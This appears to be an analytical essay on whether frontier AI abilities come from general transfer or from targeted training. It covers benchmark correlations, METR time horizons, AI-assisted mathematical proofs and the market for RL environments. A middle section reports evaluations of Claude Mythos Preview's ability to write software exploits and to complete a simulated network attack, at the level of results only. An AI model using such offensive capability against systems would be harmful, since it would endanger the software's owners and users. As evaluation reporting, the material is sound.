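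These results count against the simplest version of the contingent world. If the common factor came only from developers training models on many tasks, giving every model the same practice should have weakened it. Instead the factor became stronger, and models with more pre-training compute scored higher on it. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well models that had only been pre-trained could predict text from 2025, which was too recent to be in their training data. The models' ranking on this measure was a good predictor of their ranking on the benchmarks after practice, with an average τ of 0.78. Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore seems to come from differences in how much practice models had had for each one.

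But every model was trained on every task, with up to 50,000 examples per benchmark. The common factor in this experiment is closer to an ability to learn many kinds of task than an ability to do them without training. Better pre-training might therefore make each new skill easier for developers to teach without removing the need to teach it. Most of the 24 benchmarks were also simple multiple-choice tests, and outsiders usually can't repeat the experiment on leading commercial models.

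### Uneven abilities

Two models with similar overall scores can both be far better at some kinds of work than others. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a human professional takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from nine benchmarks.

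On science questions, contest maths and programming, the best models of the time had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings, so at one doubling every four months, computer use was roughly two years behind.

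Training could explain the gap, since a maths answer is much easier to grade than a session of clicking through a website. Models may also have reasoned well enough but lacked one necessary skill. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the computer use benchmarks, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR doubts that this explains the equally poor results on WebArena, where models could read the page's underlying text. METR's estimates for computer use are also very uncertain, because it had to guess how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

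METR found slower progress in self-driving, where the horizon of Tesla's system doubled about every 20 months. This does little to distinguish explicit training from generalisation, because nobody would expect training a language model on maths to improve a separate driving system.

AI performance probably varies even more across real work than across these benchmarks. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to use for RL, and METR suspects that people tend to create benchmarks in areas where progress is likely. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects time horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

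According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, the Cambridge researcher Adam Hunt thinks that models are becoming more uneven. He argues that the latest models keep improving at programming and complex maths, while their language quality and simple logic stagnate or get worse. He thinks this is because RL works well for code, which has clear rewards and plenty of training data, but other fields lack these. He also thinks that earlier models improved broadly as a side effect of training on a broad collection of text, and that this did not show general understanding. He is only about 40% confident, and accepts that he could be wrong if, for example, developers find a way to combine specialised models into something more general.

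Part of the stagnation Hunt describes may be a measurement problem. The Decoder has also reported Andrej Karpathy's view that progress is greatest where a computer can check the answer. It adds that gains in such fields are easier to measure than gains in writing or consulting, which have no clear score. A model's prose could improve without any benchmark showing it. GPT-6 Astra's improvement on the ARC-AGI-3 games is also some evidence against Hunt's argument, although games are easy to grade too.

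Researchers could test Hunt's argument. If models are specialising, the first component should account for less of the variance among recent models than among earlier ones, as long as each group covers a similar range of release dates and sizes. A few surprising mistakes would be much weaker evidence of specialisation. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, argues that even very capable systems will sometimes fail at tasks that seem obvious to us, and that excellent results on one type of task don't justify assuming broad ability.

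### The jump of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic calculates its own version of the capabilities index, which includes internal benchmarks, so its values are not comparable with the public ones. Up to Claude Opus 4.6, the scores of its best models had risen by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored about 5.8 points above that trend, equivalent to arriving five months early.

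We can't tell from one model whether the trend became faster. Anthropic estimated that progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the change began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6.

Mythos Preview is best known for its security abilities, but its jump on a general index seems more relevant to broad transfer. One improvement, such as larger-scale pre-training, might have made the model better at everything, or Anthropic might have added training tasks in many subjects. The index could also have risen mainly because of coding benchmarks, since it combines many scores into one number. Anthropic attributed the jump to the work of its researchers and did not share the details.

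Claude Opus 4.7 is weak evidence that Mythos Preview's jump came from the model itself rather than from better training tasks. Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, but it was only about 1 point above the old trend, which is within the margin of error. If better training tasks had been enough to produce the jump, we might expect Anthropic to have used them for both models. Outsiders also suspected that Mythos Preview was larger or had better pre-training. But Anthropic may have finished most of its work on Opus 4.7 before the new tasks were ready. A larger model may also learn more from the same practice, so even a difference in size would not show that Mythos Preview had become good at things it never practised.

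To learn more from a jump like this, researchers would have to compare the model's gain on each benchmark with the gain the index predicts. If the model improved by the predicted amount on nearly all the benchmarks, including ones Anthropic had little reason to train for, general ability would be the better explanation.

### Correlations that would separate the explanations

Epoch AI proposes finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. Suppose a new model improves by 20 points on a set of famous tests. A similar gain on obscure tests of similar difficulty would be strong evidence of transfer. If the model gains only two points on the obscure tests, most of its improvement on the famous ones probably came from training for them or for something very similar.

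Guanghan Ning ran a small version of this test when he compared Claude Opus 5 with its predecessor. Opus 5 improved much less on his private games than on ARC-AGI-3. A convincing version would need many obscure tests, because any single one might be unusually hard to improve on.

Outsiders who can't see a model's training data will find it difficult to know which tests are unusual for it. *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks* describes a way to group benchmarks by which models do well on each, without reading the questions. This can show that the same models tend to do well on two tests with different subjects, but not why. The tests may require the same ability, or developers may have trained for both. Researchers would still need an independent reason to think a test is obscure, such as a lack of commercial value or of published examples.

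The choice of benchmarks can also bias the result. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them. If researchers looked only at those benchmarks, they would underestimate transfer. They could avoid this by choosing the benchmarks before seeing any scores and publishing all the results.

Comparing models released at about the same time would help too, because it removes most of the correlation due to general progress. Giving each model brief practice with a test's format would also keep unfamiliar instructions from looking like a lack of ability. If the models that lead on famous benchmarks also led on obscure tests under these conditions, the result would be hard to explain by broad spending, since nobody would have paid for practice on those tests.

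## Successes that developers say they did not train for

Developers can see their own training data, so their statements that they didn't train a model for a skill deserve more weight than an outsider's guess. Anthropic made the best-known such claim about Claude Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have the security abilities it had shown, and attribute these abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

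The abilities were strong enough that Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. If they came from work on ordinary programming and reasoning, they are one of the best examples of transfer in a commercial model.

### What Mythos Preview achieved

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could take advantage of, and an exploit is a working attack that does so. Anthropic had used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to find vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser. Opus 4.6 succeeded in turning them into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. On the same task, Mythos Preview produced 181 exploits.

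Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test with 250 trials, five for each of 50 types of crash, on a version of Firefox without some of the browser's usual defences. Almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws, so the 181 exploits are evidence that the model was reliable, not that it made 181 different achievements. Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models when the researchers removed those two flaws from the test. It could use four different flaws in all, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

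A second test had about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash a model could cause on a scale from one to five, with five meaning control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level five in ten programs, all with the latest security fixes.

Anthropic also had the model search real software for flaws that nobody knew about. The company reports thousands that appear serious, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Outsiders can't check most of them yet, because Anthropic is keeping the details secret until the software's makers have fixed the flaws. Security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

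The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded on 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, and did so in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute can't say whether the model could attack a well-defended one.

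On average, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. That is a much smaller improvement than the rise from two exploits to 181, perhaps partly because the tests count success differently. Suppose an exploit works only if 20 things all go right. A model that gets each one right 77% of the time will succeed in about 0.5% of its attempts (0.77²⁰). If it improves to 98%, it will succeed in about 67%. A model that has only become more reliable at each part could therefore seem to have suddenly gained a new skill. This makes Anthropic's explanation more plausible, because general improvements in coding and reasoning could produce such a jump without special training.

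### What "did not explicitly train" leaves open

Carlini and colleagues began searching for undiscovered flaws partly because old benchmarks can't separate real ability from memory. If nobody knew about a flaw, no description of it can have been in the training data. This argument is sound for the OpenBSD flaw and others like it, but it doesn't apply in the same way to the Firefox test, where the flaws were already known and the model was given crashes to start from.

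Even an undiscovered flaw may be of a familiar type. Software projects usually publish their old mistakes and the corrections, and programmers write about what went wrong. A developer that trains a model on a large amount of public code will therefore give it many examples of security flaws and their fixes, without choosing security as a subject. Google's PaLM learned from translation pairs that Google had not known were in the training data. Similarly, Anthropic could truthfully say that it had not set out to teach a model security, even if the training data included a lot of material on it.

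Training in ordinary programming also includes much of the work of finding flaws. When Mythos Preview looks for a flaw, it reads the code, guesses what might go wrong, runs the program to check, and tries again if it was mistaken. Programmers do the same when they track down a bug.

The system card describes the training data as a mixture of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. After pre-training, the model went through "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". This description is too broad to show whether the training included security exercises.

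We know more about an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (October 2025) said that Claude's security skills had so far been "byproducts" of making a generally useful assistant, and that the company no longer wanted to rely on this. Anthropic had asked a small research team to make Sonnet 4.5 better at finding vulnerabilities in code, fixing them, and testing simulated systems for weaknesses. The team avoided work that would mainly help attackers, such as training in advanced exploitation.

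On Cybench, a set of security puzzles from competitions, Sonnet 4.5 had a higher success rate with one attempt than Claude Opus 4.1, released two months earlier, had with ten. Some of that improvement may have come from other changes to the model.

If Anthropic used the same training for its later models, then Mythos Preview had practised finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and the claim that it was not explicitly trained can only apply to exploiting them. Exploiting a flaw would then be fairly close to what the model had practised, because fixing a flaw and exploiting it both require understanding exactly how the program fails. The training would have covered the component skills but never the whole job.

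Opus 4.6 provides some evidence for this reading. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that the model was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, as we would expect if Anthropic had trained it to find and fix them but avoided training it to exploit them. Mythos Preview then became good at exploiting them too. If Anthropic had kept to its policy, something other than direct practice must have caused the improvement. But exploitation may be harder, in which case any better model would have become good at it later than at the other two skills.

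The system card also mentions a success outside security. External testers gave Mythos Preview a machine learning problem with an unpublished solution, and it rediscovered four of the solution's five main insights. Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to get as far as Mythos Preview did. They warned that the problem might be unusually suitable for AI, because it was well defined and the model could quickly check whether an idea had worked.

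Anthropic could test its claim by training a smaller model in the same way but without any security material, then measuring how much of the ability remained. If the smaller model could still exploit flaws, the general improvements would be the likely cause. But removing the security material would be difficult because security fixes are mixed in with ordinary code.

### A model that OpenAI trained to find flaws

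OpenAI at first described its models' security skills much as Anthropic did. *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) said that general improvements in the models "also translate" to jumps in specialised fields such as cybersecurity. One of OpenAI's main security tests had shown three such jumps, each with a new coding model.

Two months later the company released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls it the first model the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". Comparing the two models might show what direct training adds. The security test in this table is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must break into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve hidden text.

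| Score (%) | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security (capture the flag) | 67.4 | 77.6 | +10.2 |
| Working in a text terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 64.0 | 77.3 | +13.3 |
| Using a computer through its screen (OSWorld-Verified) | 38.2 | 64.7 | +26.5 |
| Freelance programming (SWE-Lancer) | 76.0 | 81.4 | +5.4 |
| Changing large programs (SWE-Bench Pro) | 56.4 | 56.8 | +0.4 |

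The security score rose by about ten points, but scores for working in a terminal and using a computer rose by more. A capture-the-flag exercise requires a lot of terminal work, so the model might have improved at it without any training in vulnerabilities. OpenAI may also have trained the model directly for terminals and screens. We therefore can't determine from the table how much the security training achieved.

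The AI Security Institute's network simulation allows a rough comparison between the companies. Mythos Preview did best, followed by Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps. GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had trained directly to find vulnerabilities, did no better than Opus 4.6 and worse than Mythos Preview, whose developer says it did not explicitly train these abilities. This counts a little against the view that direct training explains most of the differences between models. But finding a flaw in code is only one part of attacking a network, and Mythos Preview may have been a much larger model.

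Both companies say that security skills first appeared without direct training, and both later decided to train some of them directly. We should therefore expect claims that a skill was untrained to apply mostly to the first models that showed it, because later models are more likely to have been trained on it once the developer has noticed it.

### Mathematics after the 2025 Olympiad

In mathematics, developers more often attribute a success to general methods than claim they did no training for it at all. One example is the experimental OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better* quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown on how the company had planned to reach that standard.

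About a year earlier, before OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, a mathematics professor at Stanford had suggested to Brown that they work together on hard problems. Brown told him that OpenAI just had to improve general reasoning, which he thought was the most promising route, and that its models would eventually be able to help. The professor then asked Brown to try the same unsolved problem on each new reasoning model, and every answer was wrong. The Olympiad model could not solve it either, but it was the first to recognise that it had failed. It also gave no answer to the hardest problem in the Olympiad.

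Brown describes the company's strategy, not its training data. Reasoning models have routinely been trained on maths problems, so improving "general reasoning" probably included a lot of maths practice, perhaps on past Olympiad problems. The Stanford problem was a better test of transfer because there was no solution to learn from, and the model failed to solve it.

In late 2025, the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human input, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*. The solution used techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry instead of the usual ones. If the result is correct, this would be transfer within mathematics, but other mathematicians had not yet reviewed it.

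By the autumn of 2026, such results were arriving faster than people could read them. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October. That autumn's results also included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. In late November, mathematicians still had thousands of pages of AI-generated proofs to work through, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*.

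Even if all 706 results are correct, the number is hard to interpret without knowing how many problems the model attempted. Solving 706 out of 1,000 would show a broad command of mathematics, but if the model attempted 100,000, it may have solved mainly those that suited methods it already knew.

### The exponential time hypothesis

On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption behind hundreds of papers in computer science. The hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT. We have $n$ switches that can each be on or off, and a list of rules that each involve up to three switches. We want to know whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule.

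The obvious method is to try every setting. There are $2^n$ of them, which for 100 switches is about 10³⁰. Cleverer methods are faster, but the hypothesis states that in the worst case the time must still grow exponentially with $n$. To disprove it, someone has to find a method whose time grows more slowly than that. A method that took $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps would be enough, for example, and would need only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, steps for 100 switches. (This is an illustration, and the actual method is useful only in theory for now.)

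Both companies published proofs in ordinary mathematical language and in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. The Lean version of OpenAI's proof establishes a slightly weaker result than its paper, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains, but it still disproves the hypothesis.

After the announcement, NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reported that researchers had yet to verify the proofs independently. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are helping to organise a review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted it. OpenAI had given three experts ten days to make its proof easier to read, and some academics criticised the company for choosing the experts itself.

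Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that the two companies' models produced nearly identical proofs on the same day, 16 October. Two models are unlikely to find such similar proofs by luck. Their training probably had something important in common, such as the same published papers or similar practice at proving theorems. The coincidence also suggests that several models had become able to find the proof, without depending on a single lucky idea. But it doesn't show whether they found it through heavy training in this kind of mathematics or through more general reasoning.

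A human mathematician could explain how they found a proof. In The Standard's interview *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo says that a person's thought process is often more valuable than the solution, and that access to the model would be the closest substitute for it. Outsiders with access could, for example, give the model related problems to find the limits of its ability.

### The Riemann hypothesis

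In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann studied a function that is closely connected to the prime numbers. For values of $s$ above 1, it is

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, where it equals zero at the negative even integers and at infinitely many other points. Riemann hypothesized that these other points all have a real part of ½. If so, the standard estimate of the number of primes below $x$ is never wrong by much more than $\sqrt{x}$.

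On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more than people had ever written. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the statement and proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran the proof through several independent checking programs, written in different languages. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

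The proof is therefore almost certainly valid, unless all the checking programs share an unnoticed fault. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Acceptance may be slow because nobody, including Alpöge, fully understands the proof yet.

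Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (thezvi) quotes his account of who did what. He had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting, one of which was itself new, and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then took over, and Alpöge says it "far outpaced" him near the end. The argument is derived from one that the mathematician Stepanov used for a related problem. A central difficulty was that Stepanov's method relies on something that is hard to find among whole numbers. The ideas from the simpler setting led them to a substitute, a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be.

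So Claude did not solve the problem alone, and it built on existing ideas. Anthropic had already learned to be careful about giving a model such credit. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some staff claimed that it had made major research contributions by itself. When investigated, some of these contributions turned out to be good execution of an approach that a person had specified. Alpöge describes a bigger role for Claude than that, although his work for Anthropic may make him generous.

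The proof also far exceeded what experts expected from AI. Understanding AI reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Tao had also said that mathematicians value such problems partly because solving them should require either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. A model that could only repeat proofs it had practised would have been little help.

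### Why a new theorem can be a familiar kind of task

In all these cases, the answer did not exist before the model helped to find it, so the model could not have copied it. But a new answer can come from a kind of task the model has already trained on, and mathematical proof is one of the easiest kinds to practise in RL.

A developer could take a theorem that people have already proved, hide the proof, and ask the model to write one in Lean. If Lean accepts the proof, the model gets a reward. The developer could repeat this with every theorem in Mathlib, then with variations that another model invents. After enough practice, the model receives an open problem, but its task and the way of checking its answer are the same as in training. Searching for software flaws is similar, since a program can often confirm that a flaw is real. All 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 reported to Firefox's makers were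 genuine.

Chollet distinguishes between what is new to a system and what is new to its developer. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was new to both, although the skill of writing proofs probably wasn't new to either.

Reliable checking also lets a developer make up for a low success rate with many attempts. If a model has a 0.1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, and checking them in Lean will identify any valid proof. Anthropic searched OpenBSD in this way. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost nearly $20,000.

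Search can't fully explain these successes, though. Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts at the Firefox exploits, so Mythos Preview must have been much better at each attempt. Random guessing would also never produce a proof of millions of lines. But we should infer less ability from a success that took more search. A model that proves a famous theorem in ten attempts has a far better command of the subject than one that needs ten million. For the mathematical results, only the companies can say how many attempts their models made and how much practice at proofs they had. Alpöge used a model that Anthropic had not yet released (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*), so outsiders could not repeat his work to find out.

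Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI safety, thinks that the methods behind the proof should generalise to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". His claim is more about the training method than the model. If he is right, a developer could use the same method to build an excellent model for chip design or drug discovery, wherever a computer can check the results. The developer might still have to train a model separately in each field, as the targeted-training view implies. Under the stronger transfer view, the model that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis should already be better at chip design because of what it learned in mathematics.

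Understanding AI raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't reach much beyond abstract fields such as maths and coding, so that we might have models that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Some evidence points that way. In the week of the announcement, Kahn reported that many models were still poor at basic office tasks, though these were not necessarily the same models. Anthropic's system card gives an example from Mythos Preview itself, or an early version of it. A user who asked it to write a technical tutorial found four factual errors, even after twice asking it to check its facts. The model could correct each mistake once the user pointed it out, but it had no automatic checker for tutorials, as Lean is for proofs, to reject the first draft.

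## What laboratories spend on training tasks

AI developers keep their training data secret, but journalists and researchers have found out a good deal about what they buy. If a company spends heavily on spreadsheet practice, it presumably doesn't expect its model to learn spreadsheets from maths problems. In his essay of December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel turned this thought into an argument for the targeted-training view:

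1. Developers pay for environments that teach models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel.
2. A system that learned as people do would pick up these tools on the job, so practising with them beforehand would be pointless.
3. Developers know their own models and would not pay for pointless practice.
4. So developers must expect their models to keep generalising poorly.

Dwarkesh leaves the third premise unstated, but the argument needs it.

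Some people who expect rapid progress say that developers only have to build an AI researcher, which would then discover how to make models learn efficiently. Dwarkesh replies that such a researcher would not need a consultant's PowerPoint skills, yet developers are paying to teach models those skills too. He sees a similar problem in robotics. People can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little training, so the hardware must be good enough for useful work. But developers still have to go into a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes or fold laundry.

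Beren Millidge compares the payments to experts with those made in the era of expert systems, when companies paid specialists to help turn their thinking into computer programs. He says the need for so much of this work made him expect human-level AI slightly later.

Dwarkesh considers the objection that it costs less to teach a model a skill once than to have it learn the skill again for every customer. He agrees this makes sense for common tools such as browsers. But he replies that most jobs also depend on skills and knowledge specific to one company, which nobody can build in beforehand.

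That may be true of jobs, but it weakens the argument about spending. Browsers were one of his own examples of training that a good learner wouldn't need, and Excel is a common tool too. If teaching these skills once makes sense anyway, we can't infer much from developers paying for it.

### What developers buy

When Barber and Denain studied the market in early 2026, many start-ups specialised in RL environments. Older data companies such as Mercor and Surge, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, had also begun to sell environments. They could staff a large project faster than a developer could hire people. Software companies can also build environments around their own products, and Barber and Denain think OpenAI's partnerships with Shopify and Stripe probably involve some work of this kind.

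Their interviewees and an earlier report by the research firm SemiAnalysis gave these prices:

| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Replica of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A contract with one developer | Often hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars a quarter |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the ordinary price |

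One replica can support hundreds of tasks. If a developer bought a $300,000 copy of Slack and 300 tasks at $1,000 each, it would pay $600,000, or $2,000 per task.

By early 2026, demand for training tasks had spread beyond maths and code. It was growing quickly for office work such as filing expense reports, making pivot tables and updating customer records. Barber and Denain also mention a report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year, though we don't know whether it did.

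The market has grown since then. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. About 91% of that came from companies that develop large AI models. Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, reported in July that Mercor was buying Deeptune, which builds simulated workplaces for AI agents. By then Mercor's annualised revenue had doubled in four months to $2 billion. Investors valued the company at $20 billion in November.

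Mercor also sells expert answers and evaluations, so these figures don't measure spending on environments alone. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports that 60 to 70% of the money goes to contractors.

Halluminate, a company with nine employees, sells only simulated financial work. Its chief executive told Inc. Russia that its annualised revenue exceeded $50 million and that four of the five large American laboratories with closed models were paying customers. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* estimates that American companies are selling Chinese laboratories roughly half a billion dollars' worth of training data, including environments.

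Spending on training tasks is still small compared with spending on computing. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went on training, research and internal use. If Anthropic did spend $1 billion a year on environments, that would be about 8% of the $5.93 billion figure at an annual rate. But developers also have to pay for the computing a model uses when it practises on a task. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates this at around $2,400 per task, which is more than most tasks cost to buy.

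ChinaTalk describes how a developer might teach a model to make PowerPoint slides. The developer would pay a data company for a copy of PowerPoint and a marking scheme written by management consultants and designers, then use both for RL. ChinaTalk adds that when a model suddenly starts working in Slack or Google Docs, it is because its developer trained it there. This is the targeted-training view, but ChinaTalk doesn't compare models trained in Slack with models that weren't.

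### Amodei's reply

In February 2026 Dwarkesh put his argument to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei answered that Anthropic buys environments for their variety and is not trying to teach the model every skill. He compared this approach with the early history of pre-training.

OpenAI trained GPT-1 on fiction, a small and narrow sample of all text. According to Amodei, models trained on such narrow text could get better at predicting it without getting much better at other tasks. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the model began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for example, it could continue the pattern, in effect performing a rough linear regression. Amodei thinks RL is going through the same change. Developers started with maths competitions,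 moved on to code, and are now adding many other tasks. He said Anthropic wanted the data to make its models generalise, "not because we want to cover a specific document or a specific skill".

The comparison with GPT-2 suggests that variety helps, but GPT-2 was also more than ten times larger than GPT-1, so variety may not have caused all of the improvement. A broad sample of the web also contains direct examples of many tasks, just as PaLM's training data contained translations. Similarly, if a developer bought a thousand environments, its model might improve at most office work partly because it had practised most of that work.

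We could learn more from which environments a developer chooses. A developer that wants variety should be willing to buy tasks with no commercial value, as long as they differ from the ones it already has, while one that wants particular skills should buy practice in what its customers do. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers care a lot about what is valuable and measurable, and therefore expected demand for office tasks to grow very quickly. That fits a desire for particular skills better, but Amodei could reply that office work is both varied and valuable.

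Dwarkesh also asked why a model that can learn on the fly would need to be trained to use Slack. Amodei said that he could not speak for other companies. He agreed that it is puzzling that models train on trillions of words when people learn from far fewer, but he guessed that it doesn't matter. He sees training as something between human evolution and human learning. People are born with brains that evolution has organised, whereas a model starts from random weights and has to make up for that in training. Once trained, it can learn quickly from its prompt.

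On this view, a model could need an enormous amount of training and still generalise well afterwards. Amodei said that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from tasks a computer can check to tasks it can't, but gave no figures.

### How much variety might be enough

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), writing for Mechanize in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, agree with parts of both arguments. They say that models trained by RL on narrow tasks generalise poorly, as Dwarkesh believes. But they expect models to generalise better when developers train them on thousands of varied environments, much as GPT-3 could do many tasks from a few examples after training on a huge amount of text.

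Barnett and colleagues estimate how much practice a model would need if reinforcement learning (RL) used about as much computation as pre-training. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 maths problems. If each takes a person five minutes, that is about six years of continuous work. The RL used about 6 × 10²³ calculations. A thousand times as many would be comparable to what leading developers used for pre-training, and would require about 6,000 years of work. Barnett and colleagues round this to 10,000 years because nobody knows how often future models will repeat each task.

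This calculation is based on how much computing developers can afford, not on any measurement of how transfer grows with variety. It therefore doesn't show whether 10,000 years of practice would be enough. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if developers believe they need many more.

Buying 10,000 years of practice would cost about $11 billion if each task represented eight hours of work, since that comes to about 11 million tasks at $1,000 each. Barnett and colleagues suggest using existing software instead. The model would receive a detailed specification of a program and have to write one that behaves in exactly the same way. A computer could check whether the two programs match.

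Companies only occasionally need an exact copy of a program they already have, so a developer that paid to train a model to make such copies would mostly be hoping to teach it something else, such as following long instructions and recovering from mistakes. Buying many of these tasks would therefore be better evidence that a developer believes in transfer than buying many spreadsheet tasks. But Barnett and colleagues doubt that this training would produce good managers, or agents that plan well outside software.

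Ryan Greenblatt doubts that better environments will bring a sudden gain. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), he argues that developers were already improving their environments in late 2024 and 2025, and that this was one cause of the progress in that period. He thinks further improvements will probably keep progress on the same trend, because the trend has always depended on a series of such advances, though he allows that a breakthrough is possible. Claude Mythos Preview later rose above Anthropic's own trend, but Anthropic has not said whether new environments were responsible.

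Greenblatt's argument is about speed, so it is compatible with a lot of transfer. A model could generalise a little better with each new batch of environments without ever having a GPT-3 moment.

He also explains why a developer might spend so much. He estimates that practice on one difficult programming task costs $10 to $1,000 in computing, less than Mechanize's figure. It could be reasonable to spend a similar amount on the task itself, since a bad task wastes the computing. A developer could buy a million tasks at $1,000 each for $1 billion and reuse them for later models. This reasoning doesn't depend on how far the model's skills transfer.

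### Why heavy spending fits both views

Employers send people on Excel courses even though people are good at learning new software. A course is worth paying for if it makes someone competent sooner or more reliable. AI developers can have the same reasons for buying spreadsheet tasks to train their models.

Suppose a model would complete 80% of customers' spreadsheet requests through transfer alone, and $5 million of direct practice would raise this to 90%. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, so the practice would pay for itself if it raised that revenue by about 0.03%, ignoring the cost of serving the extra customers. A developer that expected its next model to reach 90% without practice might still pay for it now rather than wait a year while competitors sell a better product.

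Dwarkesh's argument also combines two abilities, generalising from training and learning permanently on the job. A model can be good at the first and still lack the second, because its weights usually stay fixed after release. It starts work at each new company like an able employee on the first day. Developers would therefore have a reason to teach common skills in advance even if models generalised well.

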